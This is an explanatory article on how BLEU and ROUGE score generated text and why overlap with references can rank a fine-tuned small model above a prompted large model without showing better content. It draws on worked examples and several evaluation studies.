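# Why BLEU and ROUGE can mislead when comparing small fine-tuned models with general-purpose large language models

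## What do BLEU and ROUGE measure, and what do they miss?

BLEU and ROUGE score machine-written text by counting the words and runs of words it shares with a *reference*, a version of the same content usually written by a person. To test a summarising program, for instance, a researcher collects a few thousand articles that already have human summaries, runs the program on each article, and measures how much of the human wording appears in the program's summaries. Scores range from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply them by 100. These *overlap metrics* are quick and nearly free to compute, so a researcher can recompute them after every change to a system, which would be impractical with human readers.

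Researchers often use these scores to choose between two kinds of system. One is a small *fine-tuned* model, a language model trained further on pairs of inputs and references from one dataset until it turns that kind of input into that kind of text. The other is a large *general-purpose* model such as GPT-5, which gets the task as written instructions and has not been trained on that dataset. The terms for prompting a model this way come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. A *zero-shot* prompt gives the model an instruction and no worked examples, a *one-shot* prompt includes one example, and a *few-shot* prompt includes several. The examples appear only in the prompt and do not change the model itself.

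Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, compared a small fine-tuned model with general-purpose models on a simple task, turning facts from a database into English sentences. The small model was T5-large, a Google model with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), which they fine-tuned separately on each of three datasets. The general-purpose models, the largest with 550 billion parameters, got a detailed instruction and three examples. On the dataset WebNLG17, T5-large reached a BLEU of 58.6, against 51.9 for GPT-5 mini and 55.5 for the best of the prompted models. On DART it led the nearest prompted model by about three points, and on WebNLG20 a prompted model, Gemma-4-31B, led by less than one. Priyanka and colleagues then had two other large models check every output against the database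 facts, and both of these LLM judges ranked all the prompted models above T5-large on all three datasets. Their ranking does not settle which system writes better, because on a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the judges missed nearly all the cases where a model had added a plausible detail. But it differs from the BLEU ranking, and anyone choosing a model on BLEU alone would not see the disagreement.

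People do choose models based on these scores. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026), a study of software that drafts traffic plans for Wisconsin road works, used BLEU and ROUGE to score models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. It concluded from those scores that fine-tuning matters more than model size at this scale. That conclusion holds only to the extent that plans sharing more words with old plans are better.

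Researchers have used BLEU and ROUGE since the early 2000s. Ehud Reiter, who has worked on text generation since 1990, recalls that by 2010 the field expected BLEU in every translation paper and ROUGE in every summarisation paper (Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*). Newer metrics have not displaced them. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found 283 metric names in papers from two conference series, with BLEU the most popular in both. In medicine, *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) counted ROUGE in 74 of 113 studies and BLEU in 60.

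### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002. They built it to stand in for human raters while a machine translation system is being developed, when a team may change the system many times and cannot pay people to read the output after each change.

One invented sentence will serve as the reference throughout, with capitals and punctuation ignored:

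*The court dismissed the appeal because it was filed two days late.*

It has 12 words. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two, a trigram three. The reference therefore holds 12 unigrams, 11 bigrams ("the court", "court dismissed" and so on), 10 trigrams and 9 runs of four words. BLEU takes each length in turn and asks what fraction of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference. This fraction is the *precision*, $p_n$:

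$$p_n = \frac{\text{number of the output's } n\text{-grams that match the reference}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

BLEU uses *clipped* counts, which credit an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so an output of "the" written twelve times has a unigram precision of 2/12. Without clipping, its precision would be perfect, because "the" occurs in the reference.

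Standard BLEU computes $p_1$ to $p_4$ and combines them by a geometric mean, which means multiplying the four and taking the fourth root:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $BP$ is the *brevity penalty*. Precision alone would favour an output that said very little and said it in the reference's words. "The court dismissed the appeal" matches perfectly at every length from one word to four, yet leaves out the reason. If $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, then

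$$BP = 1 \ \text{ if } c > r, \qquad BP = e^{\,1 - r/c} \ \text{ if } c \le r$$

The five-word output's brevity penalty is $e^{1-12/5}$, or about 0.25, which is also its BLEU score because its precisions are all 1. BLEU doesn't apply this penalty to outputs longer than the reference, but each extra word that fails to match lowers their precisions by enlarging the denominator.

Papineni and colleagues designed the BLEU formula for a whole test set (a *corpus*), not for one sentence. It adds up the matches from all the sentences, then divides by the sum of their totals. The lengths $c$ and $r$ are also sums over the test set. Lin and Och pointed out in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (2004) that the geometric mean behaves badly on a single sentence. If one factor is zero, the whole product is zero, so a sentence without a four-word match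 scores zero, however many shorter matches it has. Software for scoring single sentences usually prevents this by adding a small amount to the counts, which is called *smoothing*, and different packages do it differently.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin, then at the University of Southern California, published ROUGE ("recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation") in 2004 for judging summaries. The first word of the name marks the difference from BLEU. A summary's main duty is to bring back what the human summariser thought worth keeping, so Lin measured *recall*, the fraction of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. Recall on its own has the opposite weakness to precision. An output that copied the reference and then rambled on for another page would have a recall of 1. Papers nowadays mostly report the F1 score, which combines the two:

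$$R = \frac{\text{matches}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{matches}}{n\text{-grams in the output}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching bigrams, and both cap matches the way BLEU does. Unlike BLEU, ROUGE doesn't multiply scores across n-gram lengths, so a sentence that shares no trigram with the reference can still score on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

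ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the *longest common subsequence*, the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length is used as the number of matches in the formulas above, and the totals are the word counts of the two texts. Lin and Och compared two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each candidate shares three words and one bigram with the reference, so a BLEU that stops at bigrams scores them equally, although the gunman does the killing in the second. The longest common subsequence is "police the gunman" for the first and "the gunman" for the second, so their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

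ROUGE-L does not solve the problem in general. Lin and Och's next candidate, "the gunman police killed", scores 0.5, the same as the sentence that reverses the reference's meaning, because ROUGE-L can count only one of the candidate's two matching halves.

### A close sentence that is false and a reworded one that is true

Take two outputs for the court reference.

Output A: *The court dismissed the appeal because it was filed two weeks late.*

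Output B: *Judges threw out the appeal, which had missed the deadline by two days.*

A is false, and the error matters in a court report because the whole sentence is about how late the filing was. B is true and paraphrases the reference.

A has 12 words, and all but "weeks" match the reference. Of its 11 bigrams, all but "two weeks" and "weeks late" match. "Weeks" is the second-to-last word, so only two of the ten trigrams and two of the nine four-word sequences contain it, and the rest match. The precisions for sequences of one to four words are therefore 11/12, 9/11, 8/10 and 7/9. Their product is 7/15, or 0.467, and its fourth root is 0.83. A is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and its BLEU is 0.83.

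Five of B's 13 words match: "the" (twice), "appeal", "two" and "days". Two of its 12 bigrams match, "the appeal" and "two days", but none of its 11 trigrams or 10 four-word sequences do. The precisions are 5/13, 2/12, 0 and 0, so BLEU is 0. One common kind of smoothing adds one to the number of matches and to the total number of sequences at each length above one word, which would give B a score of about 0.16.

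ROUGE also ranks A above B, though less drastically. A and the reference have 12 words each, and 11 match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.92. Nine of the 11 bigrams in each also match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.82. The longest common subsequence has 11 words, so ROUGE-L is 0.92. For B, single-word recall is 5/12 and precision is 5/13, so ROUGE-1 is 0.40. Bigram recall is 2/11 and precision is 2/12, so ROUGE-2 is 0.17. The longest common subsequence is the four words "the appeal two days", so ROUGE-L is 0.32.

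If A and B were the whole test set, BLEU would pool their counts: 16 matching words out of 25, 11 bigrams out of 23, 8 trigrams out of 21 and 7 four-word sequences out of 19. That gives 0.46, slightly more than the 0.41 average of the two sentence scores. B no longer scores zero on its own, but its missing matches still lower the total, and a system that wrote every sentence like B would score far below one that wrote every sentence like A.

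Now suppose that whoever built the dataset had asked a second person for a reference, and that person had written:

*Judges threw out the appeal because it missed the deadline by two days.*

BLEU accepts a match with any of the references. Eleven of B's 13 words now match (all but "which" and "had"), as do 9 of its 12 bigrams, 7 of its 11 trigrams and 5 of its 10 runs of four. Its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.67, although the sentence has not changed. With ROUGE, evaluators usually score against each reference and keep the best result, which raises B's ROUGE-L from 0.32 to 0.85. A's BLEU stays at 0.83 because "weeks" occurs in neither reference, so the false sentence still scores higher, though by much less.

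If the second person's sentence had been the only reference, B would have scored 0.67 and A about 0.22, reversing their order. Two competent people described the same event, and the ranking depends on which of them the dataset's builders happened to ask. The false sentence scores higher under one reference and the true one under the other, and in neither case does a sentence's truth affect its score.

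More references narrow this gap, which is why Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to be used with several. The American government's 2005 translation evaluation supplied four for each sentence. But many datasets have only one, and even four cover only a small share of the reasonable ways to phrase something. Using several references also has a side effect, as Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn noted in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). BLEU lets an output take its matches from different references at once, so a translation can get credit for both "carry" and "take" where the original had a single verb.

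### What the counts leave out

Small changes to the court sentence show what BLEU and ROUGE miss. Replacing "filed" with "lodged" keeps the sentence true, since lawyers use either word for an appeal. Moving the reason to the front gives *Because it was filed two days late, the court dismissed the appeal*, which keeps every word. The table gives the scores against the original reference alone.

| Output | Matches for runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
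|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "weeks" for "days" (false) | 11/12, 9/11, 8/10, 7/9 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| "lodged" for "filed" (true) | 11/12, 9/11, 7/10, 5/9 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reason moved to the front (true) | 12/12, 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| B: reworded throughout (true) | 5/13, 2/12, 0/11, 0/10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The harmless synonym gets the same ROUGE scores as the factual error and a *lower* BLEU score. BLEU penalizes a changed word according to how many n-grams contain it, regardless of how much the word matters to the meaning. "Filed" is in the middle of the sentence and belongs to four four-word sequences, while "weeks" is near the end and belongs to two. Callison-Burch and colleagues make the same complaint about omissions, noting that BLEU penalizes dropping a content word no more than dropping "of" or "the".

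Some implementations reduce words to their stems before counting, as Lin and Och did in one version of their tests. This would let "kill" match "killed", but it would not let "lodged" match "filed" or "threw out" match "dismissed". METEOR, another overlap metric, accepts synonyms, but it still has to match individual words in the output to words in the reference. The words in B's "which had missed the deadline" do not pair up that way with those in "because it was filed late".

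BLEU and ROUGE-L also penalize changes in word order inconsistently. With the reason moved to the front, the sentence scores about the same on BLEU as the false sentence (0.834 against 0.827). Its ROUGE-L score falls to 0.58, because only one of the two clauses can belong to the longest common subsequence. ROUGE-L therefore scores a true sentence made from exactly the reference's words far below a false one.

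BLEU can also give high scores to word orders that no reader would accept. Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that an output can be cut wherever two neighbouring words fail to match as a bigram, and the pieces can be put in any order without losing a match. If an output has $k$ words and $b$ matching bigrams, at least $(k-b)!$ arrangements score the same or better. Their example, an 18-word translation with ten matching bigrams, has $8! = 40{,}320$. The false court sentence, with 12 words and nine matching bigrams, has six, including *late weeks the court dismissed the appeal because it was filed two*, whose BLEU is also 0.83. Replacing unmatched words with other unmatched words doesn't change the score either. With both references, B would still score 0.67 if "black helicopters" replaced "which had".

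This last weakness is less of a concern than it was in 2006. Callison-Burch and colleagues observed that the number of rearrangements BLEU does not penalize shrinks as translations get closer to a reference, and Reiter notes that large language models almost always write fluently. The other weakness, that good sentences get lower scores when they are worded differently from the reference, has become more important because a fluent model with a wide vocabulary has many good ways to say the same thing. Reiter also argues that if a model's text may be better than the human's, comparing the two does not make sense as a test of quality, since improvements on the reference lower the model's score just as mistakes do.

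The court sentences are made up and chosen to make the scores go wrong. They show that BLEU and ROUGE can score a false sentence above a true one, but not how often this happens across thousands of real outputs. Many of those sentences are partly reworded and partly copied, and the errors may average out. Experiments with human readers are needed to find out whether the scores follow their ratings in practice.

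The same problem occurs with real outputs, at least for single sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared two translations of an Arabic sentence from the 2005 evaluation. The sentence was about Iran's minister Kharazi boycotting a conference after Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One translation left out that Kharazi would stay away and muddled the accusation. The other got everything right but used "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" for "meddling". The muddled translation matched 27 words, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and 10 four-grams, close to the accurate one's 24, 19, 15 and 12. Two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation kept, giving the muddled one 3 and 2 out of 5 and the accurate one 5 and 4.

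Priyanka and colleagues give a more recent example, chosen to show a reworded output that scores badly. The database entry says that the language of Austria is Austrian German, and GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria." Seven of the output's eight words appear in at least one of the dataset's three references for this entry. Only two of its seven bigrams appear, "Austrian German" and "in Austria", and none of its trigrams do, so BLEU without smoothing is zero for this sentence. The references begin differently but all end with the words "is Austrian German", so an output that also ended with them would have matched a trigram.

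## Why does fine-tuning on a dataset raise its overlap scores so much?

The references for the Austria entry all end with "is Austrian German". A general-purpose model has no information about this pattern, while a model fine-tuned on thousands of sentences from the same dataset has been trained on many similar endings. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce such patterns, which accounts for much of the rise in overlap scores.

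### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning gives a model an input and its reference, and at each position the model predicts the reference's next word from the input and the reference words so far. (Models really work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, but the argument is the same.) The prediction is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model to lower the *cross-entropy*, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

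$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the reference and $T$ is the reference's length. Suppose after "the court" a model gives "dismissed", "rejected" and "refused" a probability of 0.2 each. The reference uses "dismissed", so this position adds $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ to the sum. If most references in the dataset also use "dismissed", training might raise its probability to 0.8, and the position then adds only 0.22. The extra probability has to come from the other words, including "rejected", which would have been just as accurate.

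More generally, if the references continue a given context with the word $w$ a fraction $q(w)$ of the time, the loss is lowest when $p(w) = q(w)$ for every word. Training therefore pulls the model towards the references' word frequencies. The model must also read the input to predict "two days" rather than "three days", so training rewards getting the facts right too. Both kinds of improvement lower the loss, and the loss value does not distinguish between them.

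The model usually favours its most probable words. Suppose the references use "dismissed" 60% of the time, "rejected" 25% and "refused" 15%. A system that always writes "dismissed" matches the reference 60% of the time. A system that varies its verbs in the same proportions as the references matches only 44.5% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2$), and one that uses the three equally often matches a third of the time. Always writing the most common word therefore gives the highest overlap score, even though "refused" is sometimes the better word.

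The advantage grows with longer n-grams. If four neighbouring words each involve a choice like this one, and the choices are independent, the first system matches all four 13% of the time and the third only 1.2%. A lead of less than two to one on single words becomes about ten to one on runs of four. Real word choices are not independent, but the same pattern appears in *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, the Wisconsin study of road-work plans. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, raised its ROUGE-1 a bit more than threefold, from 18.8 to 63.8, and its ROUGE-2 ninefold, from 6.0 to 53.9.

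These habits raise scores because the test references usually share them, since researchers tend to split a single collection into a training part and a test part. The Wisconsin team had 843 old plans and kept a tenth of them for testing. No plan contributed to both parts, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the test plans, but the test plans still come from the same department and fill in the same form. In the section on handling incidents, two standard entries make up 95.3% of the engineers' selections. A general-purpose model sees a description of the project and a question about what the section should include. All six models scored below 7.5 BLEU on this section before fine-tuning and between 41.9 and 52.9 afterwards.

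### Habits a model can pick up

A dataset's *reference style* is the patterns of wording, length, structure and content selection that its references share.

- Length. The Wisconsin incident sections average 37 words and the staging sections 238. An answer of 150 words that contained every word of a 37-word reference would still get a ROUGE-1 F1 of only 0.40.
- Copying from the opening of an article. In the news dataset CNN/DailyMail, the references are the bullet points that the newspapers published with each article, and they draw heavily on its first few sentences. For years, those sentences copied out unchanged scored about as well on ROUGE as trained summarisers.
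- Stock phrases. Radiologists write "the cardiomediastinal silhouette is normal" (the outline of the heart and the structures around it looks normal) in report after report, and the sentence recurs in the example reports printed in *Knowledge Matters* (2021).
- Templates. *Replace and Report* (2023) started from a fixed report for a healthy patient and replaced only the sentences that an abnormality made wrong. Its ROUGE-L was 36% higher than that of the best earlier systems. Its scores on clinical accuracy rose too, so the template was not the whole gain.
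- Staying close to the input. Translators who follow the word order of the original leave a habit of literal translation in their data. Datasets for rewriting text can have an extreme form of the same habit. *RT-SFT* (2026) fine-tuned four models to rewrite text in another style, and on ParaDetox, a dataset of rude comments with polite versions, all four had a lower BLEU than the rude comments themselves.
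- Adding facts. Some references contain things that the input does not. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, give an example from a dataset of Wikipedia tables, where the reference sentence calls something a "fun game" and nothing in the table does.

A model can pick up a style without memorising particular texts. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated Dutch literature and had an LLM judge compare the outputs with the originals. The outputs moved closer to the originals in writing style and narrative voice, and not only through passages copied word for word.

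Habits learned in fine-tuning can also hurt. In one Wisconsin plan, the engineer left the justification column blank. The fine-tuned model filled it in for every measure it proposed, with sentences such as "Work will be completed in 3 stages", although its input contained no such information. Engineers write such sentences in these plans, so the same sentence might have matched the reference in another plan.

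### Two parts of a score gap

A fine-tuned model can beat a general-purpose model on BLEU because it writes more like the references (*conformity*), because its content is better, or both. Better content means getting more facts right or choosing better what to include. BLEU combines the two effects in a single score, so the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

Matching the reference's wording can raise scores more than improving the content does. In the court example, correcting the false sentence would add 0.17 to its BLEU, while replacing the reference with another person's wording added 0.67 to the true sentence's BLEU. A ten-point gap between two systems could come from better content, from closer wording, or from a wording advantage large enough to outweigh the other system's better content.

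Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, came close to changing conformity alone. They prompted a 137-billion-parameter Google model to make negative restaurant reviews positive and positive ones negative. One review complained that Joe's had "gotten worse and worse" since it changed hands. The human reference only changes "worse and worse" to "better and better". The model wrote that the establishment had kept up its excellent service, "improving steadily since its change of ownership". This does what the task asks but shares almost no wording with the reference.

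Reif and colleagues had the model produce sixteen candidates for each review. Choosing the candidate closest to the original review raised BLEU against the human references from 16.1 to 49.3, with no change to the model or its candidates. But the share of rewrites that a sentiment classifier judged to have the requested sentiment fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. The best earlier systems, which unlike the prompted model were trained on this kind of data, had a BLEU of about 55, and human raters placed the prompted model's outputs level with those of one of these systems.

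Fine-tuning can improve content as well. *Simplify-This* (2026) compared fine-tuned and prompted versions of small models that simplify sentences. Human raters preferred the fine-tuned output in 46.9% of 260 comparisons and the prompted output in 31.5%, and rated the rest equal. One of the prompted models, BART-base, was never trained to follow instructions and returned 93% of the sentences unchanged under one of its prompts, which helps explain the preference. The result shows that fine-tuning can make a small model much more useful, but it provides little evidence of how that model would compare with GPT-5.

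### Showing the general-purpose model some examples

One way to estimate how much of the gain comes from conformity is to give the general-purpose model a few references from other items in the dataset. These show the usual length, format and phrasing but contain no facts about the item it has to write about. Any resulting rise in its score is mostly due to conformity, though the examples also indicate what kind of content to include.

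The Wisconsin team added three randomly chosen old plans to Qwen2.5-7B's prompt. The model's BLEU and ROUGE scores averaged 13.5 with instructions only, 45.0 with the three examples and 56.4 after fine-tuning. The examples were about other roads, yet they closed almost three quarters of the gap between instructions only and fine-tuning. The remaining 11.4 points might come from better content or from further conformity that takes several hundred plans to learn.

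*StyleRec* (2025) tested how well models could guess which instruction had produced a rewritten text. For Mistral-7B, a single example added 17.9 points of ROUGE-L, and fine-tuning added 18.6. For Llama-3-8B, the example added 64 points and fine-tuning added less than 2, so fine-tuning doesn't always teach the format better than an example.

Commit messages, the short notes in which programmers record what a code change does, are a good example of this because each project has its own conventions. One developer's message in the Apache Doris project opens with "[enhancement](jdbc catalog)". If the scorer counts brackets as separate tokens, a model's message that opens with "[improve](jdbc catalog)" matches two runs of four tokens before it mentions the change.

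*An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 sixteen examples. The model's average BLEU was 13.40 with randomly chosen examples and 19.26 with the past changes most similar to the new one. Describing the task more carefully made much less difference. Without examples, the best and worst of four prompts were only 1.26 points apart on ROUGE-L.

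The study also scored NNGen, a program that finds the most similar past change and returns its message word for word, so it cannot describe anything new about the current change. On the MCMD dataset, NNGen's BLEU was 17.98, compared with 18.04 for GPT-3.5 given sixteen similar examples.

On the same data COME, a system built around a small fine-tuned model, scored 25.07. The researchers then ran COME without retraining on a second dataset, MCMD-NT, which covers the same five programming languages, and GPT-3.5 led 32.99 to 28.63. When they retrained COME for a third dataset, it led again, 34.22 to 32.63. COME led only on the two datasets for which it had matching training data, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

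None of these scores shows whether the messages got better. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CoRaCMG*. They added one similar past change and its message, from the same project, to the prompts of five models. Three experienced programmers then rated messages for 370 changes from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness and correctness, without knowing where each message came from. The ratings in the table are averages over the three scales.

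| Author of the message | BLEU, no example | BLEU, one example | Rating, no example | Rating, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 17.24 | 3.04 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.76 | 12.26 | 3.31 | 3.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.03 | 17.25 | 3.18 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.87 | 17.42 | 3.36 | 3.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 9.94 | 13.31 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| The developers (the references) | – | – | 2.30 | – |

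Adding an example nearly doubled GPT-4o's BLEU but hardly changed its rating from programmers. They rated GPT-4.1 without an example, at a BLEU of 9.76, higher than GPT-4o with one, at 17.24. With the example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same BLEU, but their ratings differed by half a point. DeepSeek-R1's rating did improve noticeably with the example, so the example improved more than formatting for at least one model.

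The developers' own messages came last, partly because Xiong and colleagues had kept only the first line of each, which must have lowered the ratings for completeness. Still, BLEU gave the models higher scores for resembling these messages.

Examples in the prompt don't always raise the scores. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) had Llama 4 Maverick write introductions to research papers. Three examples gave the best ROUGE scores, but the gains levelled off after two, and METEOR was 0.270 with or without examples. Perhaps a large model has already learned what a paper's introduction looks like.

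A model has to be able to write a language before it can imitate a style in it. *FormosanBench* (2025) tested summaries in Taiwan's indigenous languages, which are rare in training data. GPT-4o copied the structure and wording of its examples when their content was similar, but the ROUGE scores of Mistral and Llama mostly fell when they were given ten examples or fine-tuned. Their outputs had sometimes contained names that also appeared in the references, and afterwards they contained fewer.

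### Model size after fine-tuning

If conformity accounts for most of the gap, fine-tuning should bring the scores of models of different sizes close together. Several studies found this, but a near-tie on BLEU or ROUGE suggests similar quality only if those scores would have shown a difference.

Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned twelve pre-2024 models, with 0.1 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets for turning data into text. Within a model family, BLEU tended to rise slightly with size. On the WebNLG dataset, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 0.563, and T5-large, which has about 0.7 billion, scored 0.546. T5-large scored higher on the restaurant descriptions of the E2E dataset (0.411 to 0.408) and on ViGGo, a dataset about video games (0.302 to 0.288).

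Mahapatra and Garain treated BLEU as a measure of readability and used other metrics to assess faithfulness to the data. They concluded that larger models may be less faithful, and that small models did better when references contained facts missing from the input. BLEU could not have shown either result because it is calculated without the input. They also trained all the parameters of the small models but only a small set of added parameters in the large ones, so size was not the only difference.

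In the Wisconsin study, the six models' scores ranged from 9.3 to 13.5 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the best five were within 1.3 points of each other, and Qwen2.5 averaged 56.4 with 7 billion parameters and 56.3 with 14 billion. The researchers also counted how many of the traffic measures in the old plan each model had proposed, which depends on decisions and not on phrasing. The two sizes of Qwen2.5 were close here too, with the 7-billion version proposing 51.7% of the measures and the 14-billion version 51.1%.

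So the two models, which tied on BLEU and ROUGE, probably don't differ much in how well they reproduce the engineers' decisions. Their plans could still differ in quality. The study notes that a measure missing from the old plan may be perfectly suitable, and it did not ask engineers to judge the outputs. Both models also worked from the same project description, which lacks the information needed to estimate costs, and a larger model can't make up for that.

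The tie reported in *Polypersona* (Dash, Karri and colleagues, 2025) is much less informative. They fine-tuned models of 1.1 to about 7 billion parameters to answer survey questions in the role of an invented person. BLEU ranged from 0.076 to 0.090, with the smallest model scoring highest, and ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.414 to 0.429. Many of the questions were open-ended, so a good answer could share few word sequences with the reference. A model that gave more believable answers would probably have scored about the same. The references were also simulated, so the scores don't show how closely the models resemble real respondents. Dash and colleagues say that their results do not suggest small models are inherently better.

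*Please Make it Sound like Human* (Paneru, 2026) tested how well models could turn AI-sounding passages back into the human originals that two Llama models had rewritten. BART-large, with 406 million parameters, reached a ROUGE-L of 0.566, while Mistral-7B reached only 0.464 despite being seventeen times larger. Paneru also measured how far each model moved the text from the AI average towards the human average on eleven features, such as sentence length and contractions, where 1 means matching the human average exactly. Mistral scored 1.28 and BART-large 0.83. Paneru interprets Mistral's higher score as overshoot, because on five features it went so far past the human average that it hit the scale's upper limit of 2.

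Output length was one reason. Mistral's outputs averaged 77.9 words, while the human passages averaged 50.8. At those lengths, ROUGE-L cannot exceed about 0.79, even if the output contains the entire reference in order. BART-large's outputs averaged 46.3 words, which allows a score of up to 0.95. The two models scored almost the same (55.92 and 55.68) on chrF++, an overlap metric that compares runs of characters as well as words and gives more weight to recall.

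Some of this may be a real fault. Mistral's outputs also had a much less varied vocabulary than the human passages, as they would if the model repeated itself, and readers would mind that. But a good, longer rewrite would also have scored lower on ROUGE-L, and Paneru did not ask readers to compare the two models' outputs. BART-large went through the 25,140 training pairs five times, while Mistral was trained on less than a sixth of them, once each, in 500 steps of eight pairs. Mistral may have had too little training to learn how long the human passages were.

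## Was a higher score ever shown to mean better text?

Paneru scores models without asking readers, which is common. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* that the great majority of summarisation papers report only automatic scores. Anyone who takes such a score as a sign of quality is relying on older experiments, in which researchers scored a set of systems with BLEU or ROUGE and also had people rate them. The scores and ratings often agreed, but how far that agreement extends depends on which systems the researchers tested.

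### How researchers test a metric

A metric is *valid* to the degree that it measures what people use it to measure, here text quality. To check this, researchers run several systems on the same inputs, ask people to rate the outputs, and usually report the correlation between the metric's scores and the ratings. Pearson's *r* is 1 when scores and ratings lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Kendall's τ (tau) depends only on order. It is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the two rankings match on three out of four pairs.

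Let $m_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system $i$'s output on input $j$, and $h_{ij}$ the human rating of that output. The *system-level correlation* averages both over all $n$ inputs and then correlates the averages across systems. The *text-level correlation* compares the systems' outputs for one input at a time and averages the results:

$$r_{\text{system}} = \operatorname{corr}_i\left(\bar m_i,\ \bar h_i\right), \qquad r_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_i\left(m_{ij},\ h_{ij}\right)$$

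A higher score does not always mean better text. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), ROUGE-1 correlated with human ratings at 0.78 across systems but at only 0.40 on single summaries. The correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.32 for ROUGE-2 and from 0.52 to 0.32 for ROUGE-L.

A rough model helps to explain the difference. Suppose that

$$m_{ij} = a\,q_{ij} + s_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the quality of the text and $a$ is how strongly quality moves the score. The term $s_i$ is what system $i$ gains from conformity to the reference style, and $e_{ij}$ is luck, such as whether the person who wrote reference $j$ preferred "dismissed" or "threw out". Luck can swamp quality on a single text. If it typically moves a score by 15 points (an invented figure), it moves an average over 100 texts by 1.5 points and an average over 10,000 texts by 0.15. So the system-level correlation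 is usually higher.

Averaging does not change $s_i$, though. A system that has learned the references' style gets a higher score for it on every text, and a bigger test set only measures that gain more precisely. A high system-level correlation therefore requires $s_i$ to be about the same for all the systems, or to rise with their quality.

Papineni and colleagues (2002) stated nearly this condition in a footnote to *BLEU*. A system that writes "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". They expected such penalties to cancel out between systems because "all systems are treated similarly" and because the references came from several translators with different styles.

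Correlations also depend on how much the rated texts differ in quality. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a metric on human error annotations. Its correlation with human scores was 0.47 over 4,806 passages of Chinese–English translation, but 0.02 over the 2,592 passages that people had scored highest. This metric doesn't use references, so the effect is not limited to BLEU. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found something similar for summaries, where metrics disagree with each other within any narrow range of scores, high or low.

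A metric can correlate less well with human scores across systems than on single summaries when the systems' average scores fall in a narrow range. Bhandari and colleagues tested systems that summarise an article by copying sentences from it. A metric called MoverScore correlated with human scores at 0.74 on single summaries and at 0.05 across systems, probably because the systems' averages were so close together.

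### Translation

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on English translations of Chinese news by three commercial programs and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Against two references, the programs scored 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3 out of 100, and the people scored 19.3 and 25.7. Ten native English speakers rated a sample of the translations for fluency, and ten native Chinese speakers rated the same sample and could also check it against the originals. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

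These figures are impressive, but they rest on five data points, and two of those are human translators who were far better than any program of 2002. BLEU ranked the second and third programs correctly, even though their scores were only a point apart. But it also scored the two human translators 6.4 points apart, although the Chinese speakers could not reliably distinguish them.

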